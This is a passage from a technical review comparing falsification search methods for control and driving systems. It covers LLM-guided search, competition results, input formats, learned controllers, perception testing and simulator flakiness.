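On the automatic transmission, each step of LLM-Falsifier took 82 seconds on average with gpt-5-mini. It took 11 seconds with the smaller gpt-5-nano and 4 seconds with the open model gpt-oss-20b, both at low reasoning effort. The whole evaluation cost around $100.

Formica and colleagues measured 0.36 seconds for one simulation of the transmission. At that speed, random search would take about 27 seconds, or 74 simulations, to find a violation of AT6a. LLM-Falsifier needs only 3.3 simulations but takes about four and a half minutes. The comparison is rough because the experiments ran on different machines. For the satellite model, the language model's 82 seconds per simulation would add less than 2% to the time each simulation takes.

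### What the names contribute

Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues tested which information matters by giving gpt-5-nano four versions of the prompt, each adding to the one before. The table shows the number of successful runs out of ten, with the average number of simulations in brackets.

| Requirement | Numbers and scores only | With requirement and names | With output values | With critical times |
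|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT1 | 9 (25.2) | 10 (1.4) | 10 (1.4) | 10 (1.2) |
| AT6a | 7 (42.6) | 9 (33.9) | 10 (15.3) | 10 (9.7) |
| CC1 | 10 (11.4) | 10 (1.0) | 10 (1.1) | 10 (1.0) |
| CC5 | 10 (12.0) | 5 (59.0) | 4 (49.5) | 7 (29.0) |
| NNx | 10 (1.0) | 10 (1.0) | 10 (1.0) | 10 (1.0) |

On AT1, the average fell from 25.2 simulations with unnamed inputs to 1.4 with named ones. But the prompt with names also adds the requirement, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the names. On AT6a, most of the improvement came from the output values and critical times. On CC5, the extra information made the search worse.

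The language model's first attempt broke NNx even without names, so its success there can't come from understanding the names. Perhaps a very regular first guess, such as the same value at every control point, breaks this requirement, and random search almost never produces such a guess.

### Would it work on an unfamiliar system?

The automatic transmission benchmark has appeared in papers for over a decade, and its signals have names like "throttle" and "speed". A language model's training data may include those papers, so the model could be repeating a memorised answer. Removing the names doesn't fully rule this out, because the prompt still lists seven numbers from 0 to 100 and three from 0 to 325, and a model trained on the papers might identify the benchmark from those ranges.

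There is some evidence that the models did not simply recall published solutions. Formica and colleagues published their hint for AT51 years before the tested models came out, yet LLM-Falsifier never found an input that violated AT51. On AT1, the reasoning of gpt-oss-20b read, "Need high throttle and low brake to exceed 120 speed." This is ordinary knowledge about cars, and it is enough to solve the problem without having seen it before. However, the full reasoning of gpt-5-mini, which produced the main results, was not visible.

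Even if the language model isn't recalling answers, its knowledge of cars may not help with an industrial controller whose inputs have names like "u1" and "u2". That knowledge also adds little for AT1, because full throttle without braking is a corner of the input space, and corner-random search also found a counterexample quickly in the eight-number format.

A better test would keep the requirement and replace only the signal names, first with neutral labels and then with misleading ones. If performance dropped sharply with neutral labels, the method would depend on descriptive names. Changing the gearbox's shift points would test whether the language model was recalling a memorised input, because that input might no longer work. The strongest evidence would come from private industrial models that could not have been in any language model's training data.

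The competition already has a partial test of whether signal names matter. Since 2025, it has included five synthetic systems, which are models trained on traces that satisfy a chosen formula. Their outputs have uninformative names like "b1". The LLM-Falsifier study didn't include these systems, and GLLMPro's competition entry kept the original signal names on all benchmarks, so neither isolates how names affect the search on a single system.

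### When a search stops being closed-box

ARIsTEO, FReaK and CRLFal learn only from the system's inputs and outputs, so they are closed-box, even though two of them build a model of the system. A closed-box search can also use the requirement, because it describes what the system should do and not how it works.

It is less clear whether a closed-box search may use signal names. LLM-Falsifier extracts them automatically from the Simulink files, but it uses only the names and ranges of the inputs and the outputs in the requirement. An engineer would need this information to run the simulator at all, so the search is still closed-box in the usual sense.

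A search stops being closed-box when someone uses the system's internal structure to choose inputs. ATheNA's program does not inspect the model's internals, but the researchers who wrote its hints did, so their searches as a whole were not closed-box. Searches with the students' hints were closed-box, because those hints came from a description of what each system does. LLM-Falsifier would stop being closed-box if its prompt explained how engine speed determines the gear, an extension that Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues suggest. If the transmission's block diagram was in a language model's training data, the model may already be using internal information that the prompt leaves out.

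## Comparing the methods on control systems

Most published tests of a search method come from its developers, who also choose the requirements and the input format. The falsification category of ARCH-COMP, a yearly competition for tools that test and verify cyber-physical systems, is less one-sided. The participants agree on the models and requirements in advance, and random search provides a baseline.

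### How the competition works

The 2026 models include the automatic transmission, a fuel controller, a magnet positioned by a neural network, the chain of five cars, the F-16, a steam condenser, a pacemaker and five synthetic systems. Each team runs its own tool ten times on each requirement, with at most 1,500 simulations per run, and submits the inputs it found. Khandait and colleagues then use a separate checker to test whether each input stays within the allowed ranges and breaks the requirement.

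Some submissions fail this check. FalCAuN only samples the outputs at discrete times, so the checker could not confirm some of its counterexamples. Other rejections were harmless. For example, some inputs for the fuel controller had a throttle value just below the limit of 61.2, and rounding in the results file raised it to the limit. The checker doesn't yet support the F-16 or the synthetic systems.

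Three of the tools each use a different one of the main search methods. ATheNA uses simulated annealing, guided by a mixture of robustness and an engineer's hint. ForeSee uses CMA-ES, and a tree search chooses which part of the requirement to score. ConBO-LS, which is part of Ψ-TaLiRo, uses Bayesian optimisation. No entry is a plain genetic algorithm, so the competition provides little evidence about how well those work.

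The comparison also lacks FReaK, which had the best results on nearly every requirement in 2025 but did not take part this time. The ConBO-LS figures are the ones its team submitted in 2025.

### Results with the fixed input format

In the fixed format, every tool searches over the same piecewise-constant signals. For the transmission, the pedals can change at most once every five seconds. The table gives the number of successful runs out of ten, with the average number of simulations in brackets.

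| Requirement | Random search | ATheNA | ForeSee | ConBO-LS | CRLFal | GLLMPro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT1: car below 120 | 0 | 0 | 8 (473) | 5 (1,132) | 10 (31) | 10 (1) |
| AFC27: steady fuel mixture after a throttle jump | 0 | 9 (242) | 10 (2.5) | 10 (102) | – | 10 (1.3) |
| AT6b: car below 50 for 8 s if the engine stays slow | 10 (472) | 9 (294) | 10 (252) | 6 (782) | 10 (53) | 9 (317) |
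| AT54: stay in fourth gear | 10 (48) | 10 (119) | 10 (40) | 10 (37) | 10 (23) | 10 (161) |
| AT51: stay in first gear | 10 (21) | 10 (86) | 10 (34) | 10 (10) | 10 (41) | 10 (36) |
| CC2: last gap regularly reaches 15 | 10 (12) | 10 (84) | 0 | 10 (15) | 10 (4.2) | 10 (1.1) |

No tool is best on every requirement, and Khandait and colleagues do not name a winner. GLLMPro, which uses a language model, broke AT1 on its first simulation in every run, but on AT54 it needed more than three times as many simulations as random search. CRLFal, the reinforcement-learning tool, was the most consistent on the transmission. It broke all ten requirements in every run, averaging between 13 and 53 simulations per requirement.

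Random search did surprisingly well. Excluding the synthetic systems, it broke 15 of the fixed format's 24 requirements in all ten runs. On AT6b it succeeded more often than ConBO-LS and needed fewer simulations. But it never broke AT1, AFC27 or three other requirements.

### The chance of a random hit

If a randomly drawn input breaks the requirement with probability p, the chance that N simulations include at least one failure is

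1 − (1 − p)^N.

If a random simulation has a probability p = 0.1 of failing, ten simulations find a failure 65% of the time and fifty find one 99.5% of the time. Random sampling needs only ten simulations on average, so another method can save at most nine on average, and it may use some of those to learn about the system. If p is 0.0001, a full run of 1,500 random simulations finds a failure only 14% of the time, and a method that can use the score to guide its search could do much better.

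The competition results give rough estimates of p. Each estimate below is the number of counterexamples that random search found, divided by the total number of simulations it used.

| Requirement | Estimated chance that one random input fails | Resulting chance of success in 1,500 simulations |
|---|---|---|
| AT54 | 1 in 48 | practically 100% |
| AT6b | 1 in 470 | 96% |
| CCx: every gap between the five cars above 7.5 | 1 in 1,400 | 66% |
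| AT1 | probably below 1 in 5,000 | probably below 26% |

The AT1 row gives only an upper limit on the chance of failure, because ten runs of 1,500 simulations each found no failures. If the chance were 1 in 5,000 per simulation, there would be only a 5% chance of finding no failures in all 15,000.

The true figure for AT1 is probably far lower. In Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues' example, even full throttle with no braking exceeds the limit by only 0.2, which leaves little room for any other input to exceed it. In the fixed format, four throttle and four brake values cover the first 20 seconds. If each of the eight had to lie in the most favourable tenth of its range, one random input in 100 million would qualify. But a search using only the two ends of each range would get all eight right once in 256 attempts.

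This also makes ATheNA's failure on AT1 more puzzling. Its hint has 60% of the weight and rewards inputs close to a failure-inducing one, with high throttle for the first 17 seconds and light braking for the first 25, yet ATheNA failed in all ten runs. The likely cause is annealing's shared step length, which makes it hard to push every value to its limit near a corner of the input space.

The formula also implies that, for random search, the standard deviation of the number of simulations until the first failure is about equal to the mean. An average over ten runs therefore has a standard error of roughly a third of the mean. On AT54, the averages of 48 for random search, 40 for ForeSee and 37 for ConBO-LS are too close to rank.

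### How much the input format matters

In the competition's free-form version, where each team chooses its own input format, random search broke AT51 in one of ten runs, after 923 simulations. With the fixed format, it succeeded in all ten, after about 21 simulations on average. By the same estimate as before, about 1 in 14,000 random inputs breaks AT51 in the free-form version, compared with about 1 in 21 in the fixed one. The first figure is very rough because it comes from a single success, but the difference is still large.

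ConBO-LS shows the same effect with the optimiser held constant. It broke AT51 in 0 of 10 runs with free-form inputs and in all 10 with the fixed format. Its free-form version connects the control points with a smooth curve. To break AT51, an input has to make the gearbox shift into first gear and leave it again within 2.5 seconds. Sudden pedal changes probably cause this much more often than smooth ones.

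Smooth inputs sometimes work better. On AT52, which applies the same requirement to second gear, random search needed an average of 4 simulations in the free-form version and 74 in the fixed one. An input format that works well for one requirement can therefore work poorly for another on the same model.

The number of numbers used to define the input signal matters, as well as the signal's shape. When Ramezani and colleagues ran plain Bayesian optimisation on AT6a with 8 numbers, it found a counterexample in every run, after 165 simulations on average. With 40 numbers it never found one, so the format had a larger effect than most changes of optimiser have.

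The results for ForeSee, CRLFal and FlexiFal cannot be used in this comparison. CRLFal and FlexiFal ran only in the fixed format, and the organisers copied their results into the free-form table. ForeSee's transmission results are also identical in both tables.

### Why the tools are hard to rank

The average number of simulations leaves out failed runs, so a low average can be misleading. On CCx, ATheNA succeeded in all ten free-form runs, averaging 269 simulations, but in only three of the fixed ones, averaging 47.

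A fairer measure is the total number of simulations a tool used, including those in failed runs, divided by its number of successes. On CCx with the fixed format, this comes to about 3,500 simulations per counterexample for ATheNA, 1,400 for random search and 100 for ForeSee, even though ATheNA had the lowest average of the three.

The ConBO-LS average for AT1 seems to have been calculated differently. The reported mean for its five successes is 1,131.7 simulations, but the mean of five whole numbers can't end in .7. The figure fits an average over all ten runs, with each failure counted as 1,500 simulations. In that case, the successful runs averaged about 763.

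ConBO-LS also had a smaller budget than the other tools. It searches for violations of all of a model's requirements at once and shares 1,500 simulations among them, while the other tools can use 1,500 for each requirement. Sharing one budget among the transmission's ten requirements may explain much of its weak result on AT6b.

ConBO-LS's good results on AT51 and AT54 also provide almost no evidence about Bayesian optimisation. The method samples 100 points before the optimiser starts to choose, and it found a violation of AT51 after 10 simulations on average and of AT54 after 37, so most of those failures came from the initial sample.

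Part-X, from the same toolbox, performed very differently on AT1. It also uses Gaussian processes, but divides the input space into regions and models each one separately. With the fixed format, it found a failing input in all ten runs, after about 31 simulations on average. The ConBO-LS results therefore shouldn't be generalized to all tools that model the score with Gaussian processes.

Some tools are also tuned for each requirement. For AFC27, ATheNA's hint takes the lowest throttle value, raises the values on either side of it to above 40, and then lowers it further. This produces almost exactly the throttle jump that triggers the requirement. The weight of ATheNA's robustness score is also set separately for each requirement, from 0 to 0.8. For FlexiFal, which fits a decision tree to the scores, the size of the initial sample was chosen by trial and error. The simulation counts don't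 include any of this preparation.

The starting input also affects the results. ForeSee broke AFC29, another requirement on the fuel controller, on the first simulation in all ten runs. Random search needed 25 simulations on average, so ten random first inputs almost certainly would not all fail. ForeSee must therefore start from an input that happens to fail. CMA-ES had no scores to use at that point, so the result reflects the starting input rather than the search.

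ForeSee never broke CC2, although random search did after about 12 simulations. This failure is just as hard to attribute to CMA-ES, which broke CC2 in all 50 runs in *Evaluating Optimization Solvers and Robust Semantics for Simulation-Based Falsification*, after two simulations on average. Something else in ForeSee or its setup is probably the cause.

Ten runs are also too few to distinguish tools with similar success rates. If ConBO-LS and random search were equally likely to succeed on AT6b, a split as uneven as 6 and 10 successes would occur about 9% of the time. ForeSee's 8 successes on AT1 are clearly better than random search's 0, but ForeSee could easily be as reliable as GLLMPro, which had 10.

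### Changing only the optimiser

The same 2020 study avoids many of these problems by giving every optimiser the same input format and score. It covers 19 competition requirements, with 50 runs for each combination and at most 300 simulations per run. The transmission inputs are simple, with three throttle values and two brake values at variable times.

The four optimisers are annealing, CMA-ES, Nelder–Mead and SNOBFIT. SNOBFIT fits simple local models to earlier results and uses them to choose the next inputs, so it somewhat resembles Bayesian optimisation. Nelder–Mead starts with 100 random inputs here, and the other three start from a single random point. The table gives the percentage of successful runs with ordinary robustness, with the average number of simulations in brackets.

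| Requirement | Annealing | SNOBFIT | CMA-ES | Nelder–Mead | Random search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT1 | 52 (163) | 100 (36) | 100 (46) | 86 (187) | 0 |
| AT51 | 90 (79) | 100 (10) | 36 (11) | 100 (17) | 100 (20) |
| AT54 | 88 (78) | 96 (71) | 38 (15) | 100 (60) | 98 (47) |
| AFC27 | 50 (138) | 100 (35) | 100 (4) | 72 (110) | 40 (115) |
| CC5: last gap must follow the first | 10 (148) | 10 (152) | 8 (30) | 32 (126) | 36 (149) |
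| F-16 stays above the ground | 10 (168) | 40 (136) | 32 (147) | 12 (143) | 2 (267) |
| Average success, all 19 | 68 | 76 | 68 | 72 | 66 |

SNOBFIT did best overall, but not on every requirement. The averages are close, with random search only two points behind annealing and CMA-ES, partly because many of the requirements are easy. Random search broke 8 of the 19 in every run, and two of the others were never broken by any method.

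On AT1, where failures are rare, the optimisers perform far better than random search. Annealing is the weakest of the four, as it was in the competition, though it succeeds about half the time with only five control points.

Most of CMA-ES's shortfall comes from the four gear requirements. On one of them, AT51, its successful runs took only 11 simulations on average, and the rest apparently stopped early because the score was flat. Without these four requirements, CMA-ES succeeds in 69% of runs, about the same as SNOBFIT (70%) and well above random search (58%). Restarting CMA-ES when it stops should help a lot. ForeSee, which returns to CMA-ES many times within one search, found inputs that violate all four gear requirements in every competition run.

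The study also ran each optimiser with a pass/fail score in place of the robustness score, which shows how much the robustness score contributes. On AT1, the success rate of CMA-ES dropped from 100% to 6%, so its success there depended almost entirely on the robustness score. On AFC27, its success rate stayed at 100%, still with an average of four simulations, so the robustness score can't have mattered there.

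CMA-ES must be drawing inputs that suit AFC27 from the start. Perhaps many of its first samples fall outside the allowed range and end up at the limits. A throttle signal that alternates between very low and very high values would contain the jumps that trigger this requirement. A tester who saw only the success rates might conclude that the optimiser succeeded on both requirements by following the score.

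### The same searches on learned controllers

In *When Cyber-Physical Systems Meet AI*, Song, Lyu and colleagues (2022) asked whether these searches still work when a neural network replaces the traditional controller. They trained replacement controllers for nine Simulink systems using several reinforcement-learning algorithms, including TD3, PPO and A2C. The networks received signals such as speeds and distances, not camera images. The controllers are several years old, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

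Each search had 30 runs of up to 300 simulations to break a system's main safety requirement. Two of the searches ran in Breach and two in S-TaLiRo. The table shows how many runs succeeded.

| System and controller | Nelder–Mead (Breach) | CMA-ES (Breach) | Annealing (S-TaLiRo) | SOAR (S-TaLiRo) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control, traditional | 3 | 16 | 2 | 0 |
| Cruise control, TD3 | 25 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
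| Fuel controller, traditional | 0 | 0 | 9 | 11 |
| Fuel controller, PPO | 30 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Fuel controller, A2C | 30 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Lane keeping, traditional | 30 | 27 | 24 | 30 |

Every search failed to break at least one system that another search broke. For example, CMA-ES never broke the wind turbine with its traditional controller, while Nelder–Mead broke it in all 30 runs. Song and colleagues connect this to the "no free lunch" theorem, under which no optimiser is better than the others when averaged over all possible problems.

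In the table, both Breach searches succeeded on the learned cruise and fuel controllers, where both S-TaLiRo searches failed. The reverse happened on the traditional fuel controller. S-TaLiRo's two searches, annealing and SOAR (Bayesian optimisation with restarts), are very different methods, yet they failed on the same systems. Other parts of the toolboxes, such as how they build inputs or where they start, may therefore matter more than the optimiser. Breach's usual version of Nelder–Mead starts by testing corners of the input space, which could explain why it needed only about seven simulations on the PPO fuel controller.

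Comparisons within one toolbox are safer than comparisons across toolboxes. On lane keeping with the traditional controller, SOAR found a failure-inducing input in all 30 runs, using an average of 31 simulations, while annealing found one in 24 runs, with an average of 115. This supports modelling the score, although the two methods did about equally well on the traditional fuel controller.

Song and colleagues conclude that existing searches are not effective enough on learned controllers. Their results don't fully support this, because a controller in which no search finds a failure may be safe. On the steam condenser, all four searches found a failure in the traditional controller on the first simulation, but none found one in any of its three learned replacements. Song and colleagues also report that the traditional controller overshoots its target and the learned ones don't.

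### Random search that favours extreme inputs

Several of these results could come from trying extreme inputs rather than from following the score. *Exploring Behaviors of Hybrid Systems via the Voronoi Bias over Output Signals* (2024) tests this by comparing two kinds of random search, neither of which uses the score. One draws every input value uniformly. The other follows an earlier tool called FalStar and samples the ends of each range more often. It picks the midpoint half as often as either end, and the quarter points half as often as the midpoint. It also tends to hold extreme values for longer.

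Each version had ten runs of up to 10,000 simulations on each of 40 requirements for the transmission and 18 for the five cars.

| Successful cases | Transmission, out of 400 | Five cars, out of 180 |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform random search | 237 | 36 |
| Random search favouring extremes | 359 | 179 |

On AT1, random search always succeeded when it favoured extremes and never when it sampled uniformly. On the five cars, random search with extremes also beat the two searches guided by the robustness score, the hill climber (129 successes) and CMA-ES (98), although those had only a quarter as many simulations for each requirement. On the transmission, the hill climber and CMA-ES did slightly better than random search with extremes, despite their smaller budget.

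The competition's baseline is uniform random search, so beating it on a requirement like AT1 is only weak evidence that a method makes good use of the score. Corner-random search is a tougher baseline because it finds failures at the corners almost immediately. Including both baselines would show more clearly which requirements need a guided search.

Some requirements clearly need more than random search with extremes. That method never took the engine above 4770 rpm and then down to 1000 rpm within a second, while the hill climber did so in eight of ten runs. Random search with extremes also succeeded in only two of ten runs when the gearbox had to hold third gear, then second, then third again for five seconds each. Such failures probably depend more on intermediate speeds and careful timing than on extreme pedal positions.

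## Comparing the methods on systems with learned perception

The learned controllers in the previous section received speeds and distances as numbers. Many driving systems have to estimate these from camera images or lidar (distance measurements made with laser light), often with neural networks. A car can then fail because the network's estimates are wrong, even if the controller responds correctly to them. Learned perception also changes which inputs a search can vary, how long each run takes and how smoothly the score changes with the inputs.

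### Searching over scenes instead of pixels

A colour image of 1,000 by 600 pixels contains 1.8 million numbers, so a search over pixels would have 1.8 million dimensions for a single frame, and almost every image it tried would look like noise. Search programs therefore vary a description of the scene, and the simulator renders the images from it. In the format Cheng and colleagues use for the CARLA simulator, a test specifies the routes of vehicles and pedestrians, the positions of obstacles, the timing of traffic lights, and weather such as fog, rain and sun.

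The resulting list can be short. One emergency-braking test described below has only three numbers: the car's target speed, the pedestrian's speed, and the distance at which the pedestrian starts to cross. But some scene settings are categories, such as the model of the car ahead. There is no small step between car models, so methods that rely on nearby inputs having similar scores need another way to handle these settings.

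Rendering the images and running the networks also take time. *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Amini, Naseri and Nejati, 2023) reports an average of 5.6 minutes per run for Pylot, a driving system built from several networks and a conventional controller, and 12 minutes for Transfuser, which uses a single network to turn sensor data into driving commands. At 12 minutes per run, the competition's limit of 1,500 simulations would take twelve and a half days.

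The score can also jump when the input changes only slightly. A detector either reports a pedestrian or doesn't, and the brake responds to that report. If slightly dimmer light makes the detector miss the pedestrian, the smallest gap during the run can drop from several metres to zero. Gear changes cause similar jumps, but engineers can look up when a gearbox shifts and can't look up which scenes a network will misread.

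### When a missed detection matters

A perception error is a system failure only if the vehicle then violates its requirement. A car that misses a pedestrian in one frame and detects them in the next may still brake in time. Which errors matter also depends on the requirement. Cheng and colleagues show a driving system that mistook a speed-limit sign for a stop sign and stood still for a long time. That run satisfies a requirement never to collide but would violate one to reach the destination within a time limit.

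The network's error rate on a set of test images therefore doesn't show how often the car will fail. Testing the whole system does show this, but each test takes minutes, and most tests cover situations where the network's output makes no difference.

### Compositional falsification of an emergency brake

Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia (2017), in *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components*, avoid much of this work by analysing the vehicle and the network separately. Their main example is a Simulink model of a car with an automatic emergency brake, approaching a stationary vehicle. Radar measures the distance up to 30 metres. Beyond that, the brake relies on a camera and an image classifier, AlexNet, to recognise a car ahead. The requirement is that the distance stays above zero.

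The search can choose the initial speed (0 to 40 miles per hour), the initial distance (0 to 60 metres) and the image. It works like this:

1. Replace the classifier with a perfect one, which always recognises the car, and find the combinations of speed and distance that are safe.
2. Do the same with a classifier that is always wrong.
3. Keep the combinations that are safe with the perfect classifier but end in a crash with the always-wrong one. Dreossi and colleagues call these the region of uncertainty.
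4. Look for images in this region that the real classifier gets wrong.
5. Run the complete system with those images, speeds and distances. If it crashes, report a counterexample. Otherwise, update the region and return to step 4.

The simulations in steps 1 and 2 need no images, so they search over just two numbers. They sort the combinations like this:

| Perfect classifier | Always-wrong classifier | Meaning |
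|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | Classifier errors probably don't matter |
| Crash | Crash | The brake fails even with perfect perception |
| Safe | Crash | Region of uncertainty |

The first row includes "probably" because a classifier that is wrong only some of the time could in principle cause a crash that wouldn't happen if it were always right or always wrong. For example, it might recognise the car, lose it and recognise it again, causing the brake to release halfway. The method would miss that failure.

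For step 4, the team described each image by three numbers between 0 and 1: the sideways position of the car ahead, its distance, and the brightness. They tested AlexNet on 1,000 such images. This takes little computation because querying a classifier requires no driving simulation. AlexNet mostly recognised cars in either of the two lanes and often missed cars in the middle of the road.

The 1,000 points came from a low-discrepancy sequence, which covers a space more evenly than random points do. The Halton sequence, for example, can begin 1/2, 1/4, 3/4, 1/8, 5/8 in one dimension, so new points keep falling into gaps. The team then interpolated between the results to predict AlexNet's errors on other images. The predictions were wrong for about 9% of 300 random images, which is accurate enough for choosing what to test in step 5.

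The table shows some of the resulting runs of the complete system.

| Initial speed (mph) | Initial distance (m) | Car ahead | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 40 | Missed | −24.60 |
| 27 | 45 | Missed | −23.86 |
| 31 | 56 | Missed | −24.38 |
| 25 | 45 | Missed, but harmless | +7.67 |
| 28 | 50 | Missed, but harmless | +9.93 |
| 27 | 45 | Moved sideways and recognised | +9.09 |
| 31 | 56 | Moved sideways and recognised | +12.41 |

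At 27 miles per hour from 45 metres, whether the car crashes depends on where the vehicle ahead is on the road, so the classifier is responsible for this failure. Other misses did no harm, perhaps because the classifier, unlike one that is always wrong, missed the vehicle ahead in one image but recognised it later in the approach.

The score can also jump sharply between similar runs. At a starting speed of 25 miles per hour, the run from 45 metres scores +7.67 and the run from 40 metres scores −24.60. The first score alone gives little indication that a 5-metre change in starting distance would lead to a crash.

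Dreossi and colleagues also tested a newer classifier, Inception-v3, and found an isolated error on a car 4.88 metres away. The brake uses only radar at that distance, so the error has no effect. A search that counted misclassified images would still have reported it.

In another experiment, they trained a network to recognise cows in Udacity's driving simulator, and it classified 95% of its validation images correctly. They skipped the perfect and always-wrong classifiers and directly varied the cow's position, its rotation and the amount of red in the image. Most of the misclassified images they then tried led to a collision.

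The study shows that splitting the problem can work, but not how many simulations this saves, because it doesn't compare the method with an ordinary search. The method also needs more than closed-box access, because the tester has to swap out the classifier and query it separately. That isn't possible for a system like Transfuser, whose only network maps sensor data directly to driving commands.

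Such end-to-end systems are a growing concern in industry. In *From Research to Practice*, Song, Nouri and colleagues (2026) asked staff at a car maker to rate twelve open questions about testing automated driving. The two highest-rated questions, both at 4.4 out of 5, were how the architecture should affect testing and how to argue that the testing of an end-to-end system is complete. Of the 17 studies that Song, Nouri and colleagues found relevant, 16 were about generating critical scenarios, and half of those used constraints or search.

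### Earlier search designs for perception

Methods that test the whole system have to get more out of each slow simulation. Ben Abdessalem, Nejati and colleagues (2018), in *Testing Vision-Based Control Systems Using Learnable Evolutionary Algorithms*, combined a multi-objective genetic algorithm with decision trees. A decision tree sorts tests by a series of simple questions, such as whether the pedestrian is faster than a certain speed. The search alternates between two activities:

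1. The genetic algorithm generates and simulates scenarios.
2. A decision tree learns which ranges of the scene settings contain most of the critical ones, and the genetic algorithm continues inside those ranges.

The tree also gives engineers a readable description of the dangerous conditions, which a list of failures doesn't. On an industrial automotive system, Ben Abdessalem and colleagues found 78% more distinct critical scenarios with the tree than with a baseline evolutionary search. This is good evidence for adding the tree to an evolutionary search, but it doesn't show how evolutionary search compares with annealing or Bayesian optimisation.

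Sim-ATAV, another framework from 2018, handled categories separately from continuous numbers. It chose settings such as car models with a covering array, a small set of tests in which every pair of values occurs together at least once. Ten yes-or-no settings have 1,024 combinations, but six tests can cover every pair. Simulated annealing then adjusted the continuous numbers, such as positions and speeds. A covering array can miss failures that need three particular values at once, unless it covers every triple, which takes more tests.

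SAMOTA, by Haq, Shin and Briand, followed in 2022. *PCLA* (2025) describes it as combining surrogate-assisted optimisation with many-objective search to test driving systems in CARLA. SAMOTA keeps a separate score for each requirement and uses surrogate models to decide which candidates to simulate. Haq, Shin and Briand later replaced the surrogate models with reinforcement learning in MORLOT, which changes the surroundings step by step during the run.

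VerifAI, a toolkit from Berkeley, lets a tester describe the scene once and then choose among several samplers, including random and Halton sampling, the cross-entropy method, simulated annealing and Bayesian optimisation. The tester can easily change the search method while keeping everything else the same, as a fair comparison requires.

### SimFusion: choosing a simulator for each test

Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues (2026), in *SimFusion*, reduce the cost by running some tests in a cheaper simulator. Multi-fidelity Bayesian optimisation does this too, by modelling how the scores of two simulators are related. SimFusion learns something simpler, namely whether the two simulators will agree on pass or fail:

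1. Run a set of scenarios in both simulators and record whether the verdicts agree.
2. Train a classifier to predict agreement from the scene settings.
3. Start a genetic search (NSGA-II). For each new scenario, use the cheap simulator if the predicted chance of agreement is above 80%, and the precise one otherwise.

The researchers tested two systems. Autoware Mini is a complete driving system that detects obstacles with lidar in CARLA. Its second simulator, which takes less compute, skips perception and passes on the true positions of all obstacles. FrenetiX is a motion planner, so its results are less relevant to perception. The researchers ran it in the realistic BeamNG simulator and a simple two-dimensional one.

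The experiment compared SimFusion with three alternatives: using only the fast simulator, using only the precise one, and using a surrogate model to predict the score and skipping the simulation when the predicted verdict is certain enough. All four methods used the same genetic search, with six runs each. The table gives the average number of failures per run that the precise simulator confirmed, with the average number of tests in brackets.

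| Test and time limit | Cheap only | Precise only | Surrogate | SimFusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoware Mini, pedestrian crosses (3 h) | 17 (663) | 76 (360) | 164 (310) | 247 (410) |
| Autoware Mini, car cuts in (2.5 h) | 0 (613) | 129 (320) | 88 (825) | 177 (305) |
| FrenetiX, lane change (6 h) | 6 (273) | 16 (70) | 37 (267) | 44 (118) |

Failures here include near misses as well as crashes. When the pedestrian crosses, for example, it is a failure if the moving car comes within one metre of them.

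The low-fidelity simulator alone was nearly useless for finding failures. On both systems, fewer than one in ten of its failures also occurred in the precise simulator, and it found at most about a quarter of the precise simulator's failures. The two simulators gave the same result mostly on scenarios that passed. SimFusion also missed some failures because tests that passed in the low-fidelity simulator could still fail in the precise one. When Sorokin and colleagues reran a sample of such passing pedestrian tests in the precise simulator, 20% failed.

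The surrogate model found more failures than the precise simulator alone on two of the tests, but fewer when a car cut in. The number of failures also overstates its performance. When the researchers grouped the pedestrian failures by how the cars moved, the surrogate's 164 failures per run covered only 11% of the groups. The precise simulator alone covered 60% with fewer than half as many failures, and SimFusion covered 94%.

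SimFusion was the best of the four on every test. The researchers attribute this to its predictions, but most of the gain seems to come simply from mixing the simulators. On the lane change, SimFusion found 22% more failures than a version that picked the simulator at random for each scenario. This implies that random picking found about 36 failures, while the precise simulator alone found 16.

The faster simulator's speed doesn't fully explain the gain either. On the pedestrian test, SimFusion ran only 14% more scenarios than the precise simulator alone, but 60% of its scenarios were failures, compared with about 20% for the precise simulator. Mixing the simulators apparently led the genetic search to regions with more failures, but the study doesn't identify why.

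SimFusion also needs training data, which took 7.4 hours to collect for Autoware Mini. The researchers spread this time over six searches. A tester who runs a single three-hour pedestrian search would need 10.4 hours in total, or about 152 seconds per failure. The precise simulator alone takes about 142 seconds per failure and needs no training, so SimFusion saves time only when the tester can reuse the predictions.

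### What is missing from these comparisons

None of these studies tested all four of genetic algorithms, simulated annealing, Bayesian optimisation and random search on the same camera or lidar system. Sorokin and colleagues used the same genetic algorithm throughout, and Ben Abdessalem and colleagues compared one evolutionary search with another. Their results show which additions help a genetic search but don't rank the main search methods.

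Incompatible software is one obstacle to comparing the methods. Cheng and colleagues note that researchers have built testing methods on different simulators, scene formats and driving systems, so reusing a method elsewhere takes a lot of work. Some well-known tools depend on the LGSVL simulator, which its developer no longer supports. Cheng and colleagues' platform brings five testing methods together on CARLA, but when they published it in early 2026, they had planned a systematic comparison and not yet done it.

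The other obstacle is computing time. Comparing four methods on one requirement for Pylot, with ten runs per method and 300 simulations per run, would take 12,000 simulations. At 5.6 minutes each, that is about 47 days on one computer.

The ranking of methods on control systems may not hold for systems with learned perception. Bayesian optimisation is attractive when each run takes minutes, because its own computation adds little to the total time, and many driving scenes have few enough parameters for a Gaussian process. But detectors cause jumps in the score, which make its predictions less accurate. Evolutionary searches use only the order of the scores, and they can run a whole generation in parallel. Which of these matters more is an open question. A study of it should include random search as a baseline, because random search will also find failures quickly if a detector fails in a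 large part of the scene space, as AlexNet did in the middle of the road.

### The same input can pass once and fail once

The search loop described at the beginning assumes that the same input always produces the same run, but this is often false for driving simulators. Software engineers call a test flaky if it passes on some runs and fails on others with nothing changed.

Amini and colleagues measured how often a test's verdict changes between runs. They generated 1,000 random tests for each of four set-ups and 100 for Transfuser, and ran every test ten times. The table shows the percentage of tests whose verdict changed.

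| Simulator and driving system | Stays in lane | Avoids vehicles | Avoids static objects | Reaches destination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA, built-in autopilot | 6.0 | 6.6 | 16.3 | 4.0 |
| CARLA, Pylot | 1.2 | 6.4 | 0 | 0 |
| CARLA, Transfuser | 40 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| BeamNG, built-in driver | 66.9 | 74.4 | 32.8 | 22.7 |
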